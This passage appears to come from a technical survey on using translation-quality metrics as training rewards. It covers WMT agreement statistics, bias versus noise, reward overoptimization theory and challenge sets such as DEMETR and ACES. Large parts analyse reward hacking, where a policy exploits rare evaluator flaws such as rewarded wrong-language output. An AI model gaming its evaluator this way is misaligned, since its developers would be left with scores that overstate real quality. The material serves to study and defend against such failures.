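| xCOMET | 0.459 (1st) | 0.404 (2nd) | 0.530 (3rd) | 0.443 (1st) |
| COMET-22 | 0.311 (9th) | 0.381 (4th) | 0.482 (11th) | 0.322 (7th) |
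| CometKiwi | 0.229 (16th) | 0.244 (17th) | 0.467 (12th) | 0.288 (11th) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22nd) | 0.196 (22nd) | 0.431 (23rd) | 0.151 (23rd) |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.306 (10th) | 0.298 (11th) | 0.517 (6th) | 0.223 (16th) |
| Sentinel-src | 0.262 (13th) | 0.000 (25th) | 0.429 (25th) | 0.000 (25th) |

Computing a separate correlation for each text requires no new statistic, but each correlation rests on fewer than 30 translations. If all the translations of a text are perfect except for one with a trivial error, that one is an outlier and determines the text's correlation. Pooling the differences across texts keeps the effect of such an error small.

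To check what PDP and tie-calibrated accuracy each reward, Dilanni and Deutsch used the human annotations to build artificial metrics that each detected one category of error perfectly and ignored the rest. A metric's PDP correlated strongly with the average penalty raters gave its category (a rank correlation of 0.74, against 0.30 for tie-calibrated accuracy), while its tie-calibrated accuracy correlated more with how common the category was (0.66, against 0.40 for PDP). On the 2023 English–German data, two further rounds of human rating ranked first and second among the metrics under PDP but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy.

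This evidence is partly circular. Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, so Dilanni and Deutsch favoured the statistic that matched their expectations by ranking people higher and sentinel-cand lower. That is reasonable when professionals give the ratings, but less so when the raters are unreliable.

PDP is sensitive to extreme values because it is a form of Pearson correlation. Dilanni and Deutsch perturbed the human scores in various ways and measured how far each statistic fell. PDP held up well under random noise but poorly under a single extreme score. Translations into the wrong language or dialect could have a similar effect. If raters give them zero, an evaluator can reach a high PDP largely by detecting them, even if it grades the rest poorly.

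PDP also fell less than tie-calibrated accuracy when all of one system's scores received the same bonus. Dilanni and Deutsch consider this an advantage, because system-level tests are meant to detect this bias. An evaluator meant as a reward therefore needs those tests too. A high PDP does not rule out a constant bonus for one system's style, and a policy can raise its score by adopting that style.

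### Noise averages out, but bias does not

An evaluator can be poor at judging single translations and still rank systems well. Suppose its score for each translation is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a system's average over *n* segments is

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which for 1,000 segments is 0.63 points. Now take two translations whose true quality differs by five points. The error in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 28 points, so with normally distributed errors the evaluator picks the better one only 57% of the time. Given two systems whose average quality differs by five points, it picks the better one practically every time, and even with a difference of one point it is right about 87% of the time.

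Averaging over more segments does not shrink a bias that recurs in every segment. Suppose system A is truly one point better than system B, but the evaluator overrates B's style by three points. On a single segment, it scores A higher 47% of the time. It ranks B first 76% of the time with 100 segments and 99% of the time with 1,000, so a larger test set makes the wrong ranking more likely. If the evaluator overrated both systems by three points, the bias would cancel out, so the harmful biases are those that favour some outputs over others.

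Johnny Wei and Robin Jia used this distinction in 2021 to qualify the usual view that human evaluation is always better. They treated human ratings as unbiased but noisy and metrics as biased but much less noisy. In machine translation, they found that metrics could be more accurate than people at picking the better system when there were few human ratings or the systems were close in quality. This finding holds only to the extent that the raters are unbiased, and the crowd workers who marked down free translations were biased.

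The distinction matters for training because reinforcement learning also averages over many scores. Random errors slow training but largely cancel out over thousands of updates because they push the policy in different directions, whereas a consistent bonus for some feature pushes it in the same direction every time. Either kind of error can produce the same low segment-level agreement, so that number alone can't distinguish them.

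### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

In the 2025 WMT results, GPT-4.1, prompted as a judge, had the highest system-level SPA, 0.849, but its segment-level tie-calibrated accuracy was 0.489, well below chrF's 0.554. The table gives the 2025 averages for selected evaluators over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. It also gives the 2026 figures for eight language pairs, which *Hy-MT3* reproduces from the organisers' findings.

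| Evaluator | 2025 systems (SPA) | 2025 segments (tie-calibrated accuracy) | 2026 systems (SPA) | 2026 segments (PDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| TASER-Ref (uses OpenAI's o3) | 0.846 | 0.549 | – | – |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
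| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.494 | – | – |

In 2025, sentinel-cand scored higher at segment level than GPT-4.1 and the 11 other general-purpose models that the organisers prompted as judges, but far lower than GPT-4.1 at system level. Both results make sense if GPT-4.1's errors on single segments were large but did not consistently favour particular systems. COMET-22 also had better segment scores than GPT-4.1. Its SPA was much lower, partly because some competing systems had been tuned on metrics like it.

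Tie-calibrated accuracy may also have penalized the LLM judges for giving coarse scores. The procedure can turn a small difference into a tie but can't break a tie, so a judge that gives many translations the same round number gets no credit for the pairs among them that the raters separated. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176 on segments, below the 0.193 that sentinel-src got by tying every pair.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised that chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore did so well on segments, and did not settle on an explanation. They note that the texts were deliberately difficult and longer than before, which left fewer segments per language pair, and that the languages and translation quality varied more. All three metrics depend on the quality of the human reference they compare the output with. The metrics' SPA was about 0.15 lower in the three language pairs where raters ranked the reference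 well down the list than in the five where they ranked it first. GPT-4.1, which did not use references, scored only 0.03 lower. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different languages, but it suggests that chrF's good result would not carry over to training on texts with poor references. Without references, chrF cannot be used.

In 2026, LLM judges led at both levels. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a PDP of 0.736 on segments, compared with 0.601 for chrF. The findings paper by Lavie and colleagues is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. The strong results were therefore not limited to the largest commercial models.

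It would be tempting to conclude that LLMs learned to grade single translations within a year. The models did change, but so did almost everything else about the test:

- The segment-level statistic changed from tie-calibrated accuracy to PDP. *Hy-MT3* describes the new version as "screen-based", which presumably means that it compares only translations that a rater saw side by side.
- Raters used contrastive ESA instead of standard ESA or MQM.
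- Only four of the eight language pairs, Czech–German and English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian and Icelandic, were also in the 2025 test. The others were Czech–Vietnamese, Chinese–Japanese, English–Indonesian and English–Northern Sámi.
- As WMT announced beforehand, the references were no longer translations that professionals had written from scratch. They were machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had generated and selected.

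The older metrics are a useful control because they did not change. chrF's SPA rose from 0.789 to 0.890 and CometKiwi's from 0.526 to 0.724, so those gains must come from the test itself. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 0.924 is therefore not evidence of an improvement over GPT-4.1's 0.849. The best LLM judge's lead over chrF at system level shrank from 0.060 to 0.034. The order of the older metrics also changed, with BERTScore slightly ahead of COMET-22 on segments in 2025 and well behind it in 2026.

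The LLM judges may have risen on segments partly because of the new statistic, PDP, which gives partial credit where tie-calibrated accuracy gives none. But on the 2024 English–German data, the LLM judge GEMBA-ESA ranked lower on PDP (ninth) than on tie-calibrated accuracy (seventh). Recalculating the 2025 results with PDP would show how much the statistic contributed to the rise, and running GPT-4.1 on the 2026 translations would show how much the models contributed.

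### Matching the test to the use

System-level agreement is the right test for an evaluator used to report which of two finished systems is better. SPA or pairwise accuracy measures it directly, if the systems in the test are about as close in quality as the ones the developer wants to compare.

A filter for training data applies one threshold to translations of many different texts, so its scores must be comparable across texts. Neither level measures this, and agreement within each text does not establish it. A better test is to apply the intended threshold to rated examples and count the good translations it discards and the bad ones it keeps. Garland and Berger show why the exact threshold matters by comparing two evaluators that separate good translations from bad about equally well when each uses its best threshold. A small change in the threshold makes little difference to one evaluator's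 classification but makes the other's much worse. Garland and Berger chose prompts whose results were less sensitive to the threshold because they did not know how WMT's new rating protocol would shift the human scores.

Best-of-*n* and preference optimization choose between outputs for the same input, so an evaluator used for either should be tested at the segment level, within one source text. High system-level agreement is weak evidence that it will pass. In 2025, a developer who picked Claude 4 for reranking because of its SPA of 0.833 would have had a judge with one of the lower segment-level scores. Segment-level agreement can also mislead if the outputs in the test are unlike those the policy produces. WMT's pairs come from about 20 systems, some much better than others. Samples from a single policy are usually closer in quality, which makes them harder to order. Developers should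 therefore have people rate several samples from the policy for each input, and calculate agreement on those.

The training method can also guide the choice of statistic. The reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used depends on how far each translation's score is above or below its group's average, and PDP measures agreement on that same distance. When every text has the same number of translations, PDP equals the correlation computed after subtracting each text's average from its scores. A low PDP on samples from the policy is therefore direct evidence that training would often push in the wrong direction. Because updates add up over many texts, the developer also needs to check for consistent biases at the system level.

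Developers can also build an evaluator to compare translations of the same text. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) trains a QE metric that reads the source and two translations together and predicts the difference between their human scores. An extra term in the training objective encourages the prediction to change sign when the translations swap places. For comparison, the paper also trains an ordinary metric, which scores one translation at a time, on the same data and underlying model. On the 2024 WMT data, the smaller version of PEAR raised SPA from 80.0% to 80.9% and tie-calibrated accuracy from 57.2% to 57.9%. These small gains suggest that scoring translations one at a time was not the main obstacle.

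### Why the size of a score matters

Best-of-*n* depends only on which output scores highest, so changing the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose three translations deserve 50, 60 and 100, and an evaluator gives them 10, 90 and 91. The order is correct, so pairwise accuracy is perfect. But the middle translation should be 10 points below the true average of 70, and the evaluator puts it 26 points above its own average of about 64. Training would reinforce that translation almost as strongly as the excellent one. PDP for this example is 0.66, which is some indication of the problem.

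The scale can also differ between languages. Kocmi and colleagues found that COMET, Prism and especially BLEURT had different ranges for different language pairs, so they judged the metrics by pairwise accuracy and not by how well the score differences correlated. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on artificial translations whose quality was matched across languages. Equally good translations received different scores depending on the language, and averaging a metric's scores over languages could contradict human judgment. When a developer trains one policy on many languages, subtracting the average score for each source text removes a constant advantage for one language but does not correct for a wider spread of scores, which would give that language more weight in training. WMT's 2026 averages would not reveal such a difference, because the organisers calculated PDP separately for each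 language pair.

Another question is how large a gain in the score must be before people would notice it. *To Ship or Not to Ship* counted only the direction of a difference, not its size, while *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) related the size of score differences to pairwise accuracy. For the 2025 evaluators, Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores had to be for an 80% chance that their human ratings would also differ significantly. The required difference was 3.0 points for BLEU, 6.1 for GPT-4.1 and 0.048 for CometKiwi, which scores on a much smaller scale.

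They also estimated how large a difference in the evaluator's own scores had to be for an 80% chance of statistical significance. The threshold was only 0.87 points for BLEU, 1.5 for GPT-4.1 and 0.0046 for CometKiwi. Human ratings are noisier, which explains part of the gap. Even so, a developer who trained on CometKiwi and saw a statistically significant gain of 0.005 would have about a tenth of the gain needed to expect people to see a difference too.

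## Why good agreement can fail under optimization

Agreement tests use outputs that nobody selected for their scores. Optimization favours outputs with high scores, including some that score high only because the evaluator overrates them. The share of a score increase that reflects real improvement depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed, and a correlation gives little information about that distribution.

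### Normally distributed errors

Let *V* be the quality of an output, in standard deviations above or below the policy's average, and let the evaluator's score be *U* = *V* + *E*, where the error *E* is independent of quality. Suppose both follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variance 1 for quality and *s*² for the error. The score then has variance 1 + *s*², and its covariance with quality is 1, so

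$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+s^2}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(U,V) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

If quality and error have equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 and, on average, half of any gain in the score is error.

For example, a developer might use the evaluator to select the best of 100 outputs. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the selected output scores 3.55 on average, of which 1.77 is quality and 1.77 is error. With a perfect evaluator, the selected output's quality would average 2.51. The developer therefore gets 71% of the possible improvement, while the score rises by twice as much as quality does.

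Even a weak evaluator helps under these assumptions. With a correlation of 0.4, the output chosen by best-of-100 has an average score of 6.27 and an average quality of 1.00. Drawing more samples always raises expected quality, because the gain is the correlation multiplied by the expected maximum of *n* draws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same formula and notes that true quality would never fall as the score rose if evaluators made only this kind of error.

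In the equal-variance case, the correlation between score and quality drops from 0.71 over all outputs to about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that it approaches zero as the cut-off rises, even though expected quality keeps growing. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law. It also occurs when quality and error are correlated, as long as the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error. Poor agreement among the top-scoring outputs therefore does not by itself show that further optimization would do harm.

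Under the normal model, an evaluator picks the better of two randomly chosen outputs with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. That is 75% when ρ is 0.71. Two evaluators with the same pairwise accuracy should therefore perform equally well under optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested this prediction with ten reward models trained on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold standard while the others were the evaluators for best-of-*n*. With one gold standard, quality hardly fell as *n* grew, but with another it fell noticeably for nearly every evaluator, including some with similar accuracy. The normal model cannot explain such a fall.

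### Heavy-tailed errors

One possible explanation is that the errors have heavy tails, meaning the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider errors that are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises without limit, the expected quality of the outputs that reach it eventually falls back to the policy's average.

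Two hypothetical evaluators both have errors with a variance of 3, so both correlate with quality at 0.5. One evaluator's errors are normally distributed, while the other's follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

| Score of the output | Expected quality, normal errors | Expected quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
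| 100 | 25 | 0.04 |

At a score of 3, the heavy-tailed evaluator is the more trustworthy of the two. At a score of 10, it has most likely given an ordinary output a very large error. About one output in 1,000 scores above 10, so best-of-1,000 often selects one, and the outputs it selects are worse on average than those selected by best-of-10. If the errors were normally distributed, the outputs selected by best-of-1,000 would have an average quality of 1.62.

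A KL penalty does not solve this. Suppose the starting policy produces an output scoring above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new policy could produce such outputs with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behave as before, which would raise the average score by about 10 or more. For *t* = 1,000, these outputs make up 1% of the total, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. For *t* = 1,000,000, they make up one in 100,000, and the divergence is only 0.0003. The quality of nearly all outputs stays the same. If scores were normally distributed, the same change would require a divergence that grows with *t*. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when scores have a heavy tail, for any chosen average score and any KL limit, however small, some policy exceeds that score while staying within the limit.

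The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may never find one. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty raises expected quality without limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tests for heavy tails in two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal. A search for sequences that Starling scored very highly found only texts that Llama was extremely unlikely to write. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is evidence against heavy tails in those two models, but a sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about rarer errors.

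Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, the evaluator perfectly scores outputs whose quality is more than one standard deviation from average, but its scores for the rest have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Although the error averages zero at every level of quality, nearly all very high scores go to middling outputs, and expected quality levels off at one standard deviation above average as scores rise.

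Other kinds of dependence can make optimization harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, under which it does damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong law in which worse outputs tend to receive larger errors and the overall error distribution has a heavy tail. Selecting for the score drives expected quality to its lowest possible value. In this example, quality falls faster when the error tail is lighter, so tail thickness alone is not a reliable measure of danger.

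### Errors too rare for the test set

Metrics with a fixed maximum score, such as xCOMET, cannot have heavy tails in the strict sense. They can still give a top score to a terrible output, and if this is rare, a test on ordinary outputs will probably miss it.

Suppose an evaluator has the equal-variance normal errors described earlier, apart from one flaw that it rates above everything else. The flaw appears in one of every 10,000 outputs. The probability that a test of 1,000 random outputs contains no example is

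$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.905$$

Best-of-1,000 draws 1,000 outputs for every prompt, so it returns a flawed output for the other 9.5% of prompts. In the next table, a flawed output has an assumed quality of −5.

| *n* | Prompts that receive the flaw | Average quality if the flaw did not exist | Average quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 | 1.08 |
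| 100 | 1.0% | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.72 | −2.16 |

Quality rises, levels off and then collapses, while the evaluator's score keeps rising. A developer who checked the results at *n* = 100 would find nearly the full benefit and might reasonably conclude that a larger *n* would be even better.

To find the flaw by enlarging the ordinary test set, the developer would need about 30,000 rated outputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one example. The wrong-language translations that MetricX rewarded were much easier to find, because they were already common before training.

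### How far the policy has moved

To compare amounts of optimization, researchers usually plot quality against the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-*n*, they use the formula

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

with natural logarithms. It follows from the rank of the selected output. Let *x* be the share of the policy's possible outputs that score no higher than a given output. For a random output, *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its density is *nx*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above. The result is 3.6 for *n* = 100 and 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

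This derivation assumes that the same output practically never comes up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-*n* can at most always choose the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large *n* is. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely output. It is therefore nearly exact for long, varied answers and moderate *n*, but it can be far too high when, for example, a translation model renders a short sentence the same way in half its samples.

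KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different training methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the score, which increases the divergence without adding any optimization.

A low divergence does not rule out damage either. Raising the frequency of the flaw in the earlier example from one output in 10,000 to one in ten requires a divergence of only about 0.6, a tenth of what the formula gives for best-of-1,000. Producing the flaw every time requires 9.2. A low divergence does give some protection when quality has a fixed range, because by Pinsker's inequality average quality cannot change by more than √(KL/2) of that range. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to limit possible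 gains. A divergence of 0.02 limits both the gain and the loss to 10% of the range.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality rises and falls as a policy is optimized. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT work as the gold standard. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

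With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, *a* measures the early gain and *b* measures how quickly the evaluator fails. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = *e*^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

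Larger reward models failed more slowly, and *b* fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, although the trend was less regular, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

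They attribute most of the decline to the policy producing outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depended on quality, since independent light-tailed errors would not have produced a decline.

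The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard is itself a learned evaluator. The curves show how two models come to disagree, and any mistake that both models make counts as quality. The curves also don't cover the case where a policy learns to mislead the people whose ratings trained the gold model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the findings to direct preference optimization and related methods. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the paper's results well, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact shape. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the problem persists across reinforcement learning, direct preference optimization and selection among samples.

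The effect of data size is now clearer too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold score each could reach. In theory, with *M* comparisons and a KL limit of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

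$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

*M* comparisons provide information about at most 2*M* responses, so even an ideal policy can do no better than choose the best of those. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so squaring the amount of data, say from 600 comparisons to 360,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. A developer with more data can also allow a larger KL limit, but the limit can grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

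The predicted dependence on *M* explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak scores, even when noise had flipped a third of the labels. But for the smallest evaluator, a curve in log *M* without the square root fit nearly as well. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the gap in true quality between the best possible policy and the one that optimization produces. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low average error on the test distribution guarantees low regret. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however low, there are test distributions for which a policy that is optimal for the evaluator has high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its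 starting point.

An evaluator can have a low average error and still fail as an optimization target. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and the evaluator scores every output correctly except one worthless output, which it scores 1. The best of the other outputs scores 0.99. If the worthless output makes up one in 10,000 of the test distribution, the average error is 0.0001. But a policy fully optimized against this evaluator produces the worthless output every time, because it has the highest score, so the policy's actual quality is 0.

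If every possible output has a probability of at least *p* in the test distribution, an average error of ε means that no single error can exceed ε/*p*, and the regret can be at most 2ε/*p*. This bound is useful when there are only a few possible outputs, but a language model's rarest outputs are so improbable that the bound becomes too large to be useful.

Better guarantees are possible if the policy does not move far. They use a quantity called coverage, which also appears in Aminian and colleagues' analysis of regret. For each output, square its probability under the new policy and divide by its probability under the old one. The sum over all outputs is the coverage *C*, which is 1 if the policy has not changed and grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that used to be rare. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

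$$\text{average error under the new policy} \;\le\; \sqrt{C \times \text{mean squared error under the old policy}}$$

where the average ignores the sign of the errors. For best-of-*n*, *C* is at most *n*²/(2*n* − 1), or about *n*/2. With *n* = 32, the average error can therefore be at most about four times the root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. If that error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain in the score overstates the gain in quality by no more than about 0.05. For the policy that always writes the worthless output, *C* is 10,000 and the bound is 1, which permits complete failure.

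The calculation requires the true mean squared error, including errors too rare to appear in the test. If a test of 1,000 outputs happened to contain no flawed ones, the estimated error for the evaluator in this example would be zero, and the bound would be falsely reassuring.

### Evaluators that cannot be exploited

A stricter requirement would be that raising the evaluator's average score can never lower average quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls such an evaluator unhackable. It proves that if the policy may assign any probabilities to its outputs, the only unhackable evaluators are those that rank all policies exactly as true quality does and those that give every policy the same score.

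An evaluator can rank every individual output correctly and still give a worse policy a higher average score. Suppose three responses have true qualities of 10, 6 and 0, and an evaluator scores them 10, 9 and 0. A policy that gives the best response 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time has an average quality of 7 and an average score of 7. Switching to the middle response every time raises the average score to 9 but lowers the average quality to 6. To rule out every such case, the evaluator's scores for a prompt would have to be an increasing linear function of true quality.

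The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that already score nearly as well as possible, but not if the policy must come from a finite set of options. For example, Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it omits the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions.

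Under this strict definition, a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes an evaluator hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never move from one to the other. In the example with three responses, the policy that maximizes the score always gives the best response, so full optimization would do no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable evaluator is far from certain to be hacked, and they leave open when limited optimization of one is safe.

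*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimized policy has lower true reward than the policy it started from. Under this definition, which is closer to what a developer needs to know, small ranking mistakes no longer count unless they leave the policy worse than before. An evaluator that correlates with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour can still be hackable in this sense.

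*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) sets out conditions under which almost any objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. It also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The rare-flaw example shows the same pattern on a small scale, since best-of-100 achieved an average quality of 1.71, while selecting with the same evaluator at *n* = 10,000 would have ruined most outputs.

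## Challenge sets and unfamiliar domains

If a flaw appears in one of every 10,000 outputs, a developer needs about 30,000 ratings of ordinary outputs to be fairly sure of seeing it at least once. A challenge set takes much less work. Its builders write outputs that contain the suspected error and check how the evaluator scores them. They don't need human ratings because they already know which output is worse.

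### Inserting one error at a time

The usual method is to take a good output, make one controlled change that worsens it, and check whether the score falls. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj et al., 2022) applied this method to 14 translation metrics. In one item, the original translation says that the Chinese consulate in Houston opened in 1979, and the altered version changes only the year, to 1997. In another, the original says that a committee "recommended" a resignation, and the altered version says that it "didn't recommend" it. A metric passes an item only if it scores the original higher than the altered version, and a tie counts as a failure.

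The changes had to be plausible. For example, the builders would not change "from 1920 to 1930" to "from 1940 to 1930", because the result would be illogical as well as wrong.

DEMETR contains 31,000 examples covering 35 kinds of change, with about 1,000 examples of most kinds. Its creators took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected any serious errors before adding errors of their own. They classed a missing full stop as minor, replacing "church" with "building" as major, and a wrong number, a wrong name or a reversed meaning as critical. The table shows how often six of the metrics preferred the undamaged translation.

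| Metric | Uses a reference | Critical errors | Minor errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 80.3% | 72.5% | 78.7% |
| chrF2 | Yes | 91.3% | 83.7% | 88.8% |
| COMET | Yes | 96.2% | 93.5% | 94.8% |
| Prism | Yes | 98.7% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Prism-QE | No | 96.7% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| COMET-QE | No | 84.5% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

COMET-QE's worst failure was on translations unrelated to the source. It scored the real translation higher only about half the time, no better than guessing. It also did poorly on changed numbers and genders, and in 88% of cases it scored a sentence higher without its final full stop. These failures were hard to predict from agreement with human ratings. In the Microsoft comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, a closely related version of COMET that also used no reference identified the better system almost as often as standard COMET did. Competing systems rarely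 produce a fluent translation of some other sentence, so the training data and the agreement test would both have contained few such errors.

A metric can also pass an item by a tiny margin. To measure the margin, Karpinska and colleagues divided the fall in score by the fall that an empty output would cause:

$$z = \frac{\text{score(original)} - \text{score(altered)}}{\text{score(original)} - \text{score(empty)}}$$

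Suppose a metric gives the 1979 translation 0.85, the 1997 version 0.84 and an empty output 0.05. The metric passes, but *z* is only 0.0125. Real values were often this small. The learned metrics' average *z* ranged from 0.004 to 0.07 for wrong numbers, and from 0.09 to 0.72 for a word repeated four times. BERTScore penalized lowercasing a whole sentence about seven times as heavily as a wrong number.

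These margins matter more for training than the pass rate. Candidate translations from a policy usually differ in several ways at once. If a wrong year lowers the score by 0.01 and slightly smoother wording raises it by 0.02, best-of-*n* selects the smoother translation with the wrong year. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would do more to remove harmless repetitions than false dates. The ratio is a rough measure, however, because it depends on how the metric scores an empty output.

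### Making the wrong answer look right

Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) argued in *ACES* that changing a number in an otherwise identical translation was too easy a test. Their challenge set has 36,476 examples covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. Each example has a source, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. The good translation may have flaws, as long as it is better than the incorrect one.

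The challenge set tests metrics on names and numbers at three levels of difficulty. One reference translation lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. At the easiest level, the two translations are identical except that the incorrect one replaces Madonna with "Garza". At the middle level, the incorrect translation is the reference itself with the name changed, and the good one is worded much like the reference. At the hardest level, the good translation has the right names but quite different wording, so a metric that mainly rewards overlap with the reference will choose the translation with "Garza". The hardest level is closer to the conditions in training, where the accurate candidate may not be the one that most resembles the reference.

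Other items can be solved only by reading the source. In one, the German sentence refers to a female baker, the English reference has only "baker", and the metric has to score "the female baker" above "the male baker". Amrhein and colleagues concluded that developers should give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference. They also recommended combining metrics with different strengths.

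ACES also includes translations into the wrong language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Metrics that used no reference had particular trouble with these. So a test for the flaw that ruined the MetricX training run in *Mending the Holes* had been public since 2022.

The ACES challenge set deliberately includes easy items to detect when a new version of a metric gets worse at something an earlier version could do. *ACES* (2023) reran the set on the 2023 metrics and reported no clear winner, with highly variable changes between the 2022 and 2023 versions of the same metrics. A developer who updates an evaluator therefore has to repeat the tests.

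### Breakers and builders at WMT

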